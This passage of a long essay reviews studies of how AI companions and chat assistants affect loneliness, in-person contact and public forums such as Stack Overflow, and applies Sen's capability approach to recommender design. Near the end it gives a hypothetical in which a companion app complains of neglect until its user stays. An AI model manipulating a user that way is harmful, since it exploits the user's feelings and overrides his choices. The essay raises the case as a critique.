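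OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a larger trial in 2025, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who used ChatGPT more each day reported more loneliness and less socialising, but they largely chose how long to chat, so this result is a correlation despite the randomisation. Everyone had a chatbot, as in the four-week trials by Kirk and colleagues, so the trial did not test how people would have fared without one. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* notes that ChatGPT is not tuned for emotional support and that the trial excluded under-18s.

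Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what they compare the chatbot with. De Freitas cites a six-week trial in which students who got a wellness companion became less lonely than students who got no app. Li and colleagues found that a chatbot was no better than a journal and worse than a human partner, which could also be true of the wellness companion.

The length of a study matters because people may gradually give up different activities to make time for the chatbot. Let $s$ be the share of chatbot time that would otherwise have gone to friends, with the rest coming from time alone. If an hour with the chatbot brings a gain of $g$ when it replaces an hour alone and a loss of $l$ when it replaces an hour with friends, the average effect per hour is

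$$(1-s)\,g - s\,l$$

Suppose an hour with the chatbot adds 2 points to a user's welfare when it replaces other time, but subtracts 4 when it replaces time with friends. If the share of chatbot time taken from friends, $s$, is 20%, she gains 0.8 points an hour on average. If it is 50%, she loses 1 point. The break-even share is one-third. In a two-week trial, people can fit ten minutes of chatting into spare moments, so $s$ may be close to zero. Over a year, they might start turning down invitations, which could raise $s$ enough for the same chatbot to harm them. The Character.AI follow-up did not measure $s$, because it recorded how much time people spent with others and not what they would have done without the chatbot.

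AI companions do seem to replace some human contact. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey that De Freitas cites, a third of American teenagers said they had taken a serious matter to an AI companion instead of another person. The survey does not show how often they did so, or whether the person they avoided would have listened.

### Who gains and who loses

By this arithmetic, isolated people might gain most from a companion, since they have little time with friends to lose. Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan argue the opposite in "How AI companions could deepen social inequality" (*Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026). According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), they expect people with strong ties to use companions as a supplement, for example to rehearse a difficult conversation before having it with a friend. They expect isolated people to be more likely to use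 a companion as a substitute, and think they may lose social skills through lack of practice. Social ties would then be a conversion factor, a condition that affects how much someone can benefit from the same app.

Their article bases its framework on existing studies, not a new experiment. Earlier research on internet use gives some support to the fear of growing inequality, but also shows that early harm from a new technology may not last. Robert Kraut, a co-author of both Character.AI studies, found in 1998 that new internet users became slightly lonelier and more depressed. When his team followed up the same households, these effects had largely disappeared. In a second sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for people with more social support and worse ones for people with less.

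The first Character.AI study supports only part of the argument. Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to come for companionship. Among users in general, wellbeing was 0.49 points higher for each standard deviation increase in network size. This difference was not clearly smaller among those who came for companionship, as it should be if companions made up for missing friends. The margin of error allows for a reduction of up to 0.14 points, so companions might make up for at most about 30% of the disadvantage of having a smaller network.

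Overall intensity showed the opposite pattern. Among people whose networks were one SD smaller than average, each additional SD of intensity was associated with 0.36 points higher wellbeing, compared with 0.14 points among those whose networks were one SD larger than average. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* instead links intense use among people with small networks to poor wellbeing. People with small networks did have lower wellbeing on average, but the more intensive users among them reported higher wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefits of having friends. Another possible explanation is that chatbots help people with few friends the most, and a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish the two.

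Dunn thinks companions could be valuable for isolated people, such as some elderly adults, unlike the students in the texting trial, who had many opportunities to meet others. SmarterArticles also describes a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 90% of whom reported loneliness. Thirty said, without being asked, that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, but if even a few of the thirty were right, that benefit could matter more than a small average loss of wellbeing. A trial could offer a companion, a human texting partner or neither to people with few friends and to people with many, and compare the effects.

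Estimates of how many people use companions vary with the question. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults online have social or emotional interactions with AI, and that a third of these users consider it a friend. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports on a survey of Americans and Britons aged 18 to 34, in which nearly 80% reported some experience with chatbots for companionship. But fewer than 10% of 25- to 34-year-olds, the most attached age group, felt a bond with an AI system.

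People may also use chatbots because professional help is hard to approach. In a survey of 3,800 people, 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal matters with a chatbot, and 37% with a psychologist (Reuters, *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*, 2026). Friends came first, at 68% (Insurance Journal, *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows*, 2026).

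In November 2026 Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that a third had used AI as a companion. These users were lonelier than the other respondents, though Gallup warns that the survey cannot show why. Most of them must still have had a strong in-person friendship, because about 93% of all respondents had at least one. Even if everyone without such a friendship used an AI companion, nearly 80% of companion users would have a strong in-person friend.

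The survey also shows why asking people what helps may not be enough. Six in ten said they often or always scroll through online content when lonely, and those who did found it about as helpful as others found spending time with someone in person. Yet young people with strong in-person friendships were lonely less often, while the quality of online-only friendships made no comparable difference. Those with no friendships of either kind were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. Wellbeing was also more closely linked to safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than to online habits, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026).

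## Two weeks without AI assistants, and the decline of public forums

People mostly use ChatGPT for practical help rather than company. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of over a million conversations in which practical guidance, information and writing made up about 77% of use, while only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection.

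Such use could improve or harm someone's social life. An assistant that drafts a report in ten minutes may free an evening for friends, but a man who asks ChatGPT how to get red wine out of a carpet might otherwise have called his mother. Zhao and colleagues tried to find out which effect is stronger by taking assistants away from people who already used them.

### How the break worked

Between May and July 2026, the researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, had done so for at least a month, and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. About 84% said they used it mostly for productivity, and a fifth had never used it for social purposes. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day.

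A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites. It also checked each person's recent ChatGPT conversations, including those on phones and other computers. The researchers could learn about the use of other companies' assistants on phones only if participants admitted it. Among those who finished, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group kept to their break.

The control group also took a short break, as in the 2020 Facebook experiment. *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers did this to make the study's aims harder to guess and to keep dropout similar in the two groups. But 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group (a fifth of participants overall), perhaps because the control group stood to earn a bonus of $5.71 and the others $80. The researchers adjusted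 for the missing answers, but the adjustment works only if the data they collected explain who dropped out.

### Less lonely, but not happier

| Outcome | Effect of the longer break, in SD |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 |
| Loneliness two weeks after use resumed | −0.16 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 |
| Number of people met each day | +0.15 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
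| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Time spent socialising, on average | +0.13 (not significant) |
| Time spent working | −0.05 (not significant) |

Emotional state and general wellbeing did not change significantly, so a questionnaire about mood alone would have missed the effect.

The average difference in time spent socialising was not significant, but the gap between the groups widened by 0.024 SD a day, or about 0.3 SD over the two weeks if it widened steadily. People may take some days to start asking others for help or to fill their spare time with company.

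People who lost their assistants did not work longer or socialise less, which suggests that assistants had not mainly been freeing time for friends. But the study measured hours and not output, so people may have got less done in the same working day.

### Asking a person instead

Zhao and colleagues suggest that everyday requests for help also maintain ties. A woman who asks a colleague about a spreadsheet may also hear about his daughter's exams, and he may come to her with a question the next day. If she asks ChatGPT instead, she can get the explanation without this contact. Losing even a few such exchanges could add up. A man who asks ChatGPT six questions a day, and would otherwise have taken one in twenty of them to another person, would miss about two conversations a week.

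Some participants described turning to people instead of AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues, but only 7.7% of the written answers from the two-week group explicitly mentioned this. If those people alone had produced the whole effect on loneliness, each would have had to become about 1.3 SD less lonely, which is hardly plausible in two weeks. Another 9.2% of answers mentioned more free time or fewer distractions because people spent less time on their devices. Time away from screens may therefore matter as much as asking people for help. Overall, 41.5% of answers described better social interactions, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% worse or mixed ones.

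The timing of the surveys gives some further support. People who socialised more after one week tended to be less lonely at the end, even after adjusting for how they had started. This is better than measuring both at once, as the year-long follow-up of Character.AI users did. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to socialise more, and they describe this analysis as exploratory.

If assistants crowd out other people, the heaviest users should gain most from a break, but the effect on loneliness did not depend on how long people said they used AI each day. It was larger for those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues think this may be because AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, though early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways.

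The study surveyed only the people who gave up AI, so it did not measure the effect on the people they turned to instead. A father may be glad of a phone call about a carpet, while a colleague may be annoyed by the fifth interruption of the morning.

### How firm the loneliness result is

The researchers chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.30 SD, three times the 0.10 SD they found. Surveying people repeatedly made their main analysis precise enough to detect smaller effects, and its p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. With this precision, a study would detect a true effect of 0.10 SD only about 60% of the time. Studies with such limited power tend to overestimate the effects they do detect.

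The main analysis also departed from the preregistered plan, which was to compare the groups at the end of the two weeks, adjusting for their starting scores. The researchers instead used all five surveys and added demographic information. They report that the planned method gave estimates of similar size and direction. This is reassuring about the size of the effect, but an estimate of 0.10 SD from the final survey alone could easily fall short of statistical significance.

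As in the experiments that paid people to leave Facebook, participants knew what they had given up and may have expected to benefit. In the follow-up survey, the two-week group reported using AI 0.43 SD less than the control group, but the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference. These records were too noisy to rule out a real reduction. If people overstated how much they had cut back, they may also have overstated how much less lonely they felt.

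As in the Facebook study, requiring people to accept a set payment probably excluded those who would find a break hardest. Only 1,250 of the 7,900 people screened met all the conditions. OpenAI funded the participants' payments but had no role in the design or analysis, and the result is hardly favourable to its product.

On this evidence, a break from AI assistants more likely than not reduces loneliness slightly. There is weaker evidence that this is mainly because people ask each other for help they would otherwise have got from an assistant.

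### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

An assistant can also replace help from strangers. On Stack Overflow, programmers post questions, volunteers answer them, and the answers stay online for anyone with the same problem. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives monthly counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
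| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts leave out deleted questions. Since moderators and users have had longer to delete old questions than new ones, the true fall is probably steeper. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* gives different figures for some months, such as 1,076 for June 2026 compared with KIberblick's 1,705, but shows a collapse on the same scale.

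Stack Overflow had already lost nearly half its monthly questions before ChatGPT existed. To separate the effect of ChatGPT from this earlier decline, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared the site with four similar forums. Two were for programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT then did badly. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each side changed:

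$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\text{Stack Overflow after} \,/\, \text{Stack Overflow before}}{\text{other forums after} \,/\, \text{other forums before}} - 1$$

Weekly questions and answers on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000, or by 33%, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that by the end of April 2023, posting had fallen 25% relative to other forums. An 11% fall on those forums, for instance, would produce this figure (0.67/0.89 − 1 ≈ −25%). The researchers regard the estimate as a lower bound because some people on the other forums also used ChatGPT.

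They did not extend the comparison beyond 2023, because by then models had become available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics. Extending the earlier trend gives a rough substitute. Before ChatGPT, weekly posts on Stack Overflow were falling by about 7,000 a year. At that rate, the site would still have had more than half as many posts in September 2026 as in 2022. Instead, it had less than 1% as many questions as in November 2022. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools in the company's surveys rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. It is hard to think of another change large enough to explain most of the fall.

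*LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) compares similar periods before and after ChatGPT's release and finds that volunteers also posted 22% fewer answers, and that 26% fewer questions had an answer the asker accepted. Experienced users cut back on answering more than on asking, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that they got less recognition for their help as the audience shrank.

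### Easy questions and hard ones

The loss would matter less if the questions people stopped posting were only simple ones that the site had already answered many times. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade a sample of 54,600 questions by difficulty. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. They conclude that AI is eroding easy knowledge first while complex knowledge persists.

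These are shares of a rapidly shrinking total. Han and colleagues studied mainly questions about the programming language Python, but if the same shares applied to the whole site, basic questions would have fallen from about 37,000 a month to 280. Advanced questions would have fallen by a smaller proportion, from about 16,000 to 2,200, but that is still a loss of roughly six in seven.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes earlier research in which posts on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's release, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or 1,672 a month. By September 2026, the whole site was receiving fewer than 1,672 questions a month. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in the votes posts received, which suggests that useful posts were disappearing along with poor ones.

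### Why Reddit held up at first

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, estimated that ChatGPT had reduced daily visits to Stack Overflow by about 12%, or a million people. They found no detectable fall in posting on Reddit, where programmers discuss many of the same topics. They attribute the difference to "social fabric", meaning the bonds between members. Reddit's programming communities are more sociable than Stack Overflow, which concentrates on exchanging information that a chatbot can supply.

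However, the two sites differ in other ways. People also go to Reddit for news, opinions and jokes, which ChatGPT was less likely to replace. Burtch and colleagues relied on earlier research for the claim that ties were stronger on Reddit, and their data end in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. The result suggests that social ties protect a community, but it doesn't show how Reddit's programmers were doing in 2026.

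It is also hard to reconcile with the deactivation experiment, in which some participants had been asking ChatGPT things they could have asked relatives and colleagues. Perhaps people with strong ties stay in touch but lose the habit of asking each other for help. A count of Reddit posts would not show this, because a community could post as much as before while its members solved fewer problems together.

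A similar change may be under way on GitHub, where programmers share code and review each other's changes. *Coding Alone?* finds that how much a person produces there has become less closely linked to how much they take part in public exchanges. Contact with new people and other projects declined less steeply. The study measured participation directly, but its suggestion that AI replaced some of these exchanges is an interpretation.

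### What a thumbs-up leaves out

Suppose a programmer gets a correct answer from an assistant and saves the 30 minutes she would have waited for one on Stack Overflow. If she had posted her question, 200 people would later have found the answer and saved five minutes each. Some of them can now get equally good help from their own assistants. If $a$ is the share who can, the net effect of her choice in minutes is

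$$30 - 200 \times (1-a) \times 5$$

Her choice saves 20 minutes overall if assistants can help 99% of those people, but loses 70 minutes if they can help only 90%. It breaks even at 97%. She would give the same thumbs-up in every case, because she saves 30 minutes whatever happens to the others. The people who needed the public answer cannot complain, because they do not know that it would have existed. Testing two versions of the assistant on different users would not reveal the loss either if users of both versions stopped posting.

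The share $a$ is probably close to 100% for a common Python error and lower for a fault in software released last week. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues feared that $a$ would fall over time, because models learn from public answers and would have fewer to learn from. So far, models have kept getting better at programming while Stack Overflow has declined. A model that can read a program's code and test its own repairs also depends less on forum posts. But when a user and an assistant work out a new solution together, it usually stays in a conversation that only the user and the company can see, which gives the company data that its competitors lack.

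In October 2026, Stack Overflow's head of community replied to predictions of the site's death by arguing that people were confusing a new way of reaching knowledge with the loss of that knowledge (Slashdot, *Stack Overflow: 'Reports of Our Death are Greatly Exaggerated'*, 2026). This is fair for the site's old answers, since people can still read them and models can pass on what they learned from them. It is less convincing for problems that nobody has yet solved in public.

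A calculation in minutes also omits the relationships that can form when one person answers another's question. Burtch and colleagues point out that collaboration, mentoring and finding work all depend on contact between people, and that junior members, who have the fewest contacts, may lose the most. Zhao and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their experiment, and want developers to judge assistants by how they affect people's opportunities to connect and work together, as well as by what each user gets done.

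## The proposal to judge systems by people's capabilities

Zhao and colleagues urge developers to consider people's opportunities to connect, which is close to an idea that Amartya Sen has defended since the 1970s. Sen argues that a person's well-being depends on what she can do and be, and that neither her possessions nor her satisfaction is a reliable measure of this.

Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, builds the argument around a disabled man who gets half as much satisfaction from any given income as someone who is easy to please. Suppose the two have £100 to share, and the other man's satisfaction is the square root of his income. (Sen gives no figures beyond the half.)

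| | Disabled man | Other man | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | £50 → 3.5 | £50 → 7.1 | 10.6 |
| Largest total | £20 → 2.2 | £80 → 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Equal satisfaction | £80 → 4.5 | £20 → 4.5 | 8.9 |

Anyone who wants the largest total will give the disabled man £20, so he gets fewer pounds as well as less out of each one. A company that maximised its users' total satisfaction would have a similar reason to neglect people who are hard to satisfy, such as blind users who need a description of every image.

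A society that equalised satisfaction would give the disabled man £80 in this example. But Sen then supposes that the man has a cheerful temperament or expects little, and so is as satisfied as anyone else on the same income. The society would now give him nothing extra, even though he still can't get about.

Counting what he has would not help either. The philosopher John Rawls compares people by "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income, and this man may have as much of them as his neighbours. Sen says that valuing goods without looking at what they do for people is a kind of fetishism. The man lacks the ability to move around, which Sen calls a basic capability. Other examples are being able to meet one's nutritional needs and to take part in the community's social life.

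Sen adds that the case against judging welfare by goods or satisfaction does not depend on the case for capabilities. A reader can therefore accept that star ratings are a poor measure of welfare and still doubt that capabilities are a better one.

### From goods to opportunities

In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) judges a person's life by both her functionings and her capabilities. Sen illustrates the difference in other works by comparing someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. They share the functioning of being undernourished, but only the person fasting has the capability to be well fed.

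People also differ in what they can get out of the same goods. Sen describes two poor people. The less poor one buys and eats more food but ends up more undernourished because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Metabolism and disease are personal conversion factors. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) also describes social factors, and environmental factors such as climate and location. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) points out that a bicycle gives people mobility only if personal, social and environmental conditions all allow it. A woman who owns one may be unable to ride it, or may live where neighbours harass women who cycle or where floods cut off the road for half the year.

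In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen puts this in notation. Slightly simplified, a person's capability set is

$$Q = \{\, f(x) : x \in X,\ f \in F \,\}$$

Here $X$ contains the bundles of goods she could have, $F$ contains the ways she is able to use them, and $f(x)$ is the combination of functionings that results from one bundle and one way of using it. $Q$ therefore contains every combination of functionings she could achieve. The widower who can't get to his choir and the neighbour who prefers to stay in might have the same pension and the same $X$. But driving is in $F$ only for the neighbour, so only the neighbour's $Q$ includes an evening with the choir.

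The goods that people need also depend on what others have. Sen borrows Adam Smith's example of appearing in public without shame, which takes better clothes in some societies than in others. In a richer society, people need more goods even to follow what others are talking about. TikTok users may be in this position. In Bursztyn and colleagues' study, the average user wanted $55 to quit alone but would have paid to have the app switched off for everyone. If most students discuss what they saw on TikTok, a student needs the app to join conversations she could once have joined without it, so the app would have given her no new capability.

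### Contentment that has adjusted to circumstances

In the 1985 lectures, Sen examines three meanings economists have given "utility": pleasure, the fulfilment of desires, and choice. These correspond roughly to what companies learn from satisfaction surveys, from asking users what they want to see, and from clicks, respectively.

Sen thinks pleasure is valuable but can't be the only thing that is. Religion, propaganda or social pressure may make an ill, overworked and exploited person content, but Sen does not accept that such a person is doing well. Someone can also still value a thing she has learned to be happy without. Desires adjust in a similar way. Sen writes that "the defeated and the downtrodden come to lack the courage to desire things" that luckier people want without a second thought. People also make choices for many reasons, so a man who chooses to spend his Saturday driving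 his great-aunt to the seaside may be no better off for it.

These arguments underlie the idea of adaptive preferences, but adjusting to circumstances can be healthy. A footballer who retires with a ruined knee and comes to love chess has adapted sensibly. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster distinguishes people who deliberately change what they want from people whose wants shift without their noticing, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach must be sour.

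An outsider will struggle to tell whether the widower prefers to stay at home or has got used to having no later bus, although restoring a missing option provides some evidence. If the council ran a later bus and he went back to his choir, he had probably been content at home only because he had adjusted to the timetable. If he stayed at home, he might have preferred that all along, or he might have lost the wish to go.

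There is little evidence so far that feeds or companion systems produce adaptation of this kind. Sen was writing about lasting deprivation, whereas most trials of companions have run for a month or less. Brown (2025) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommendation algorithms influence who people are, as well as what they do, by directing their attention. The X experiment fits this claim, since users who turned on the algorithm followed new accounts and changed some of their opinions. This shows that a feed can shape preferences, but not that it has made anyone content with less.

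### Nussbaum's list

Sen has repeatedly declined to say which capabilities matter most. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten in *Women and Human Development* (2000): life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment.

Affiliation means being able to live with and for other people, to show concern for them and imagine their situation, and to be treated as someone of equal worth. Under this definition, giving support matters as well as receiving it. A companion system might therefore make a user feel understood every evening without helping them support anyone else. In Li and colleagues' trial, students were more likely to respond with empathy to a fellow student than to the chatbot.

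Control over one's environment is a capability with a material side (property and work) and a political side (taking part in the decisions that govern one's life). *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) argues that automated decisions can weaken this capability if people cannot contest them, and that opaque systems can weaken practical reason, the ability to form and pursue one's own idea of a good life.

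The difference between functionings and capabilities also affects how to interpret the election experiment. People who left Facebook signed fewer petitions online. If they could easily have found the petitions elsewhere and didn't care to, they lost a functioning but not a capability. If Facebook was the only place where their town's campaigns were visible, they lost both. The experiment measured only what people did, so its data can't distinguish these two cases.

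### What follows for recommenders

In *The capability approach and a critique of the design of digital spaces*, Ramachandran and Sgarro (2025) extend Sen's argument to technology companies, which they accuse of equating clicks with welfare. In an earlier version of the paper, Sgarro and Ramachandran (2023) point out that this is convenient for the companies, because if whatever people click on is good for them, a company's interests can never conflict with its users'.

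In their view, satisfaction surveys have the same flaw and don't make people think either. Someone who gives four stars to close the fifth pop-up of the day has not considered whether the app belongs in her life.

The main example in Sgarro and Ramachandran's article on platform design is a man scrolling through X. He wants to keep scrolling then, but scrolling may not be part of his idea of a good life. His desire may also depend on a false belief about medicine, or the company may have helped to create it. They call the endless feed an "unfreedom" because it narrows to match his past behaviour and he can't easily move to another network while everyone he knows stays on X.

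They also say that scrolling crowds out time with other people, for which the deactivation experiments gave only mixed evidence.

Sgarro and Ramachandran think the approach suits public digital spaces best. They argue that consumers have no general right to decide what a company sells, but that people do have a right to a say in how they interact with each other. This reasoning fits social networks well but is harder to apply to a companion system, which one person uses alone, unless the effect on friends who see less of that person also counts.

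In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) criticise the usual justification for recommenders, which is that they can find items that are good for people by estimating their preferences. They argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare relate, and that it relies on economic theories that behavioural scientists and philosophers have discredited.

Suppose a woman with arthritis clicks on a video about a miracle cure. Her click reveals that she preferred this video to the others only if she noticed the others. Her preference is independent of the feed only if weeks of recommendations had not made her curious about such cures. Satisfying that preference helps her only if the cure is harmless. A recommender could predict her click perfectly even if all three conditions failed.

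Khosrowi and Beck propose a research programme to give recommenders a sound theory of welfare. The programme could lead to a better theory of preferences as easily as to one based on capabilities.

Although the capability approach has a reputation for being too abstract for engineers, *From Explanation to Recommendation* (Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, 2022) used it to set standards for algorithmic recourse, which is advice on how to get a different decision from a model. For example, telling a rejected loan applicant to earn £5,000 more is useless if she has no way to do so.

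*From Engagement to Empowerment* (Vineis and Tolomei, 2026) goes further and formally maps the components of a recommender onto the concepts of the capability approach. The table illustrates how such a mapping can work, using Sen's definitions rather than the paper's formal version. The example is an invented app for local events, which the widower opens one morning.

| Part of the system | Capability concept | In the widower's case |
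|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | Goods that exist | 300 events, including a lunchtime singing group within walking distance |
| User profile | Should record conversion factors | Records his clicks but not his eyesight or lack of a car |
| Ranking model | Acts as a conversion factor itself | Favours online quizzes, because he has clicked on them before |
| List on the screen | Opportunities he can realistically find | Ten quizzes, with the singing group in 140th place |
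| Click | Functioning he chooses | He joins a quiz |
| Evaluation metric | Judgement about what is valuable | Counts the quiz as a success |
| Retraining | Effect of today's choice on later opportunities | Moves the singing group further down |

Vineis and Tolomei report structural and recursive gaps that limit users' real opportunities. In this example, the profile's lack of information about eyesight and transport would be a structural gap. Retraining would create a recursive gap, because each quiz he joins makes the singing group harder to find. Predicting his clicks more accurately would not help, because he can't click on events he isn't shown.

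Vineis and Tolomei also argue that research on fairness, diversity and transparency has tended to fix one stage at a time. A more diverse list might include the singing group, but that would not help the widower if the details were in tiny grey print. The mapping helps designers find such combinations of problems. It does not show how much the singing group is worth compared with the quiz, so Vineis and Tolomei want users to take part in the design.

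### Paternalism and people's own choices

Capabilities, in Sen's phrase, are opportunities that people have "reason to value". Critics object that someone must then decide which reasons are good enough, and that a technology company is poorly suited to do so.

The economist Robert Sugden has developed a full alternative, most recently in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He thinks economists should address people who are deciding what to agree to among themselves, instead of advising an imaginary planner who decides what is good for them. For him, what matters is that each person has the opportunity to get whatever she might want and is willing to pay for. She doesn't have to justify her wants, and they can change from day to day. Sugden and two co-authors have also criticised economists who correct people's choices for "mistakes", because these economists assume that everyone has an error-free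 inner self with consistent preferences, which psychology gives little reason to believe in. The same criticism applies to Kleinberg and colleagues' reflective self.

Defenders of the capability approach reply that they want to widen people's options and leave them free to ignore the new ones. Someone who could go to choir practice but skips it every week doesn't count as worse off. This reply works better for buses than for feeds, because a council can add a late bus without cancelling an early one, while a feed has only a few places near the top. If a platform puts a residents' meeting first, it has to move down something the user might have liked better, so it has to judge what is worth seeing.

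Sgarro and Ramachandran want people to settle such judgements by deliberating together. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that users help design recommenders instead of leaving the company to set the goals. Either approach would be fairer than having engineers choose alone. But a user who only wants football highlights may not care whether a company or a panel of fellow users overruled her.

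Sugden's view gives less support to engagement optimisation than one might expect. Sugden values opportunities even if a person does not currently want them, so the lack of a late bus is a loss to the widower however content he is. Sugden also does not claim that clicks reveal what is good for people. Followers of Sen and of Sugden could both favour letting people choose their own ranking system or take their contacts with them when they leave a network.

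They would still disagree about a woman who has all these options, understands them, and every night picks a feed that she calls a waste of time the next morning. Sugden would accept her choice as hers to make. Sgarro and Ramachandran distinguish preferences from values that have survived scrutiny, and would give weight to what she says in the morning. More data on her viewing would not settle this, because the dispute is about which of her judgements should have authority.

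The capability framework has a related limit, which Sen concedes in *Human Rights and Capabilities*. It can't adequately deal with freedom of process, which concerns how something comes about. Suppose a man tells his companion app goodnight, and the app complains of being neglected until he stays. If he would have stayed without the complaint, he had the same options and spent the same evening, but the company that runs the app still manipulated him. An evaluation based on capabilities would need a separate rule against such manipulation.

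### Disagreement over the list

Sen wants each society to work out its own list of capabilities through public reasoning, while Nussbaum thinks some belong on every list and leaves the details to local decisions. *Measuring justice in machine learning* warns that people may fail to agree on any list, which would make the approach impractical and hard for the public to understand.

Researchers who measure wellbeing face a similar difficulty. *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* (Docherty and Biega, 2022) cites a review that found 45 versions of eudaimonic wellbeing and 63 ways of measuring them. A company that uses a wellbeing questionnaire also adopts a list, in this case one chosen by the psychologists who wrote the questions.

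People can also agree on some comparisons without agreeing on how much each capability matters. Sen calls this dominance: if one option is better in some respect and worse in none, it is better overall. Suppose a panel scores three versions of an app from 0 to 10 on users' opportunities to see friends and to follow local politics. Version A scores 6 and 5, version B scores 5 and 4, and version C scores 4 and 7. A beats B whatever the weights. To compare A with C, let $w$ be the weight on seeing friends:

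$$6w + 5(1-w) > 4w + 7(1-w) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w > 0.5$$

The panel therefore doesn't need an exact weight. It only has to decide whether seeing friends matters more than following politics.

Often, though, neither of two systems will be better on every count. Leaving Facebook before the 2020 election, for example, improved people's mood but made them worse at recognising real news. Ranking systems with such trade-offs requires weighting each capability, and Sen accepts that the weights will depend on the culture. Disagreement over the list of capabilities limits how many systems the approach can rank, but it is no reason to ignore the cases where one system is better on every count.

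### Whether the approach is too individualistic

Another objection is that Sen and Nussbaum count only what happens to individuals, and so value a community only for what it does for its members' lives. If so, measuring capabilities might miss the same social losses that ratings miss. Docherty and Biega similarly object that wellbeing measures and screen-time tools leave users responsible for problems caused by social and political conditions.

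The usual answer is that groups have capabilities too. The sociologist Peter Evans argued in 2002 that people gain many freedoms only through organisations such as trade unions and village councils. For example, each student can keep using TikTok or quit on their own, but only the students together could bring about a campus without it. Listing each student's options separately would therefore omit the one that the average participant preferred.

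Sen replied to Evans that such capabilities depend on other people but still matter because of what they do for individual lives. Suppose, for example, that the widower's choir has 14 members and needs 12 to perform. If two members leave to spend their evenings with a companion system, the choir can still perform, but if a third leaves, the remaining 11 lose the chance to do so. These 11 individual losses would show up in a survey of all the members but not in a survey of only the three who left.

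Much of the disagreement is therefore about whom researchers survey, and they can largely resolve it by including people who don't use the system. The remaining disagreement is partly about cause, since none of the three people who left ended the concerts single-handedly, and researchers who evaluate people one at a time might blame none of them. It is also partly philosophical, about whether a choir or a language has value beyond its value to people's lives. Nussbaum and Sen would say no, but a company can survey the people left behind without settling that question.

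### Repairing the existing measures

Designers could perhaps avoid all this by improving their existing measures. What I Learn's *Preferences in Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes Luke Thorburn, Jonathan Stray and Priyanjana Bengani, who suggest asking people what they want as well as watching what they do, and using models that separate motives, behaviour and outcomes. Such a model could distinguish a man who checks a news site every ten minutes out of anxiety from one who checks it because he enjoys politics.

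*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) explicitly defines welfare as net utility for systems that recommend places and activities, and gives two criteria that these systems can check before making a suggestion. The paper notes that travel reduces the user's welfare whether or not she enjoys the outing. Suppose a jazz club would give her 8 points of enjoyment and a nearby café 5, but the journey to the club would subtract 6 points and the journey to the café 1. The café is the better suggestion, by 4 points to 2, even if people who have been to both rate the club more highly.

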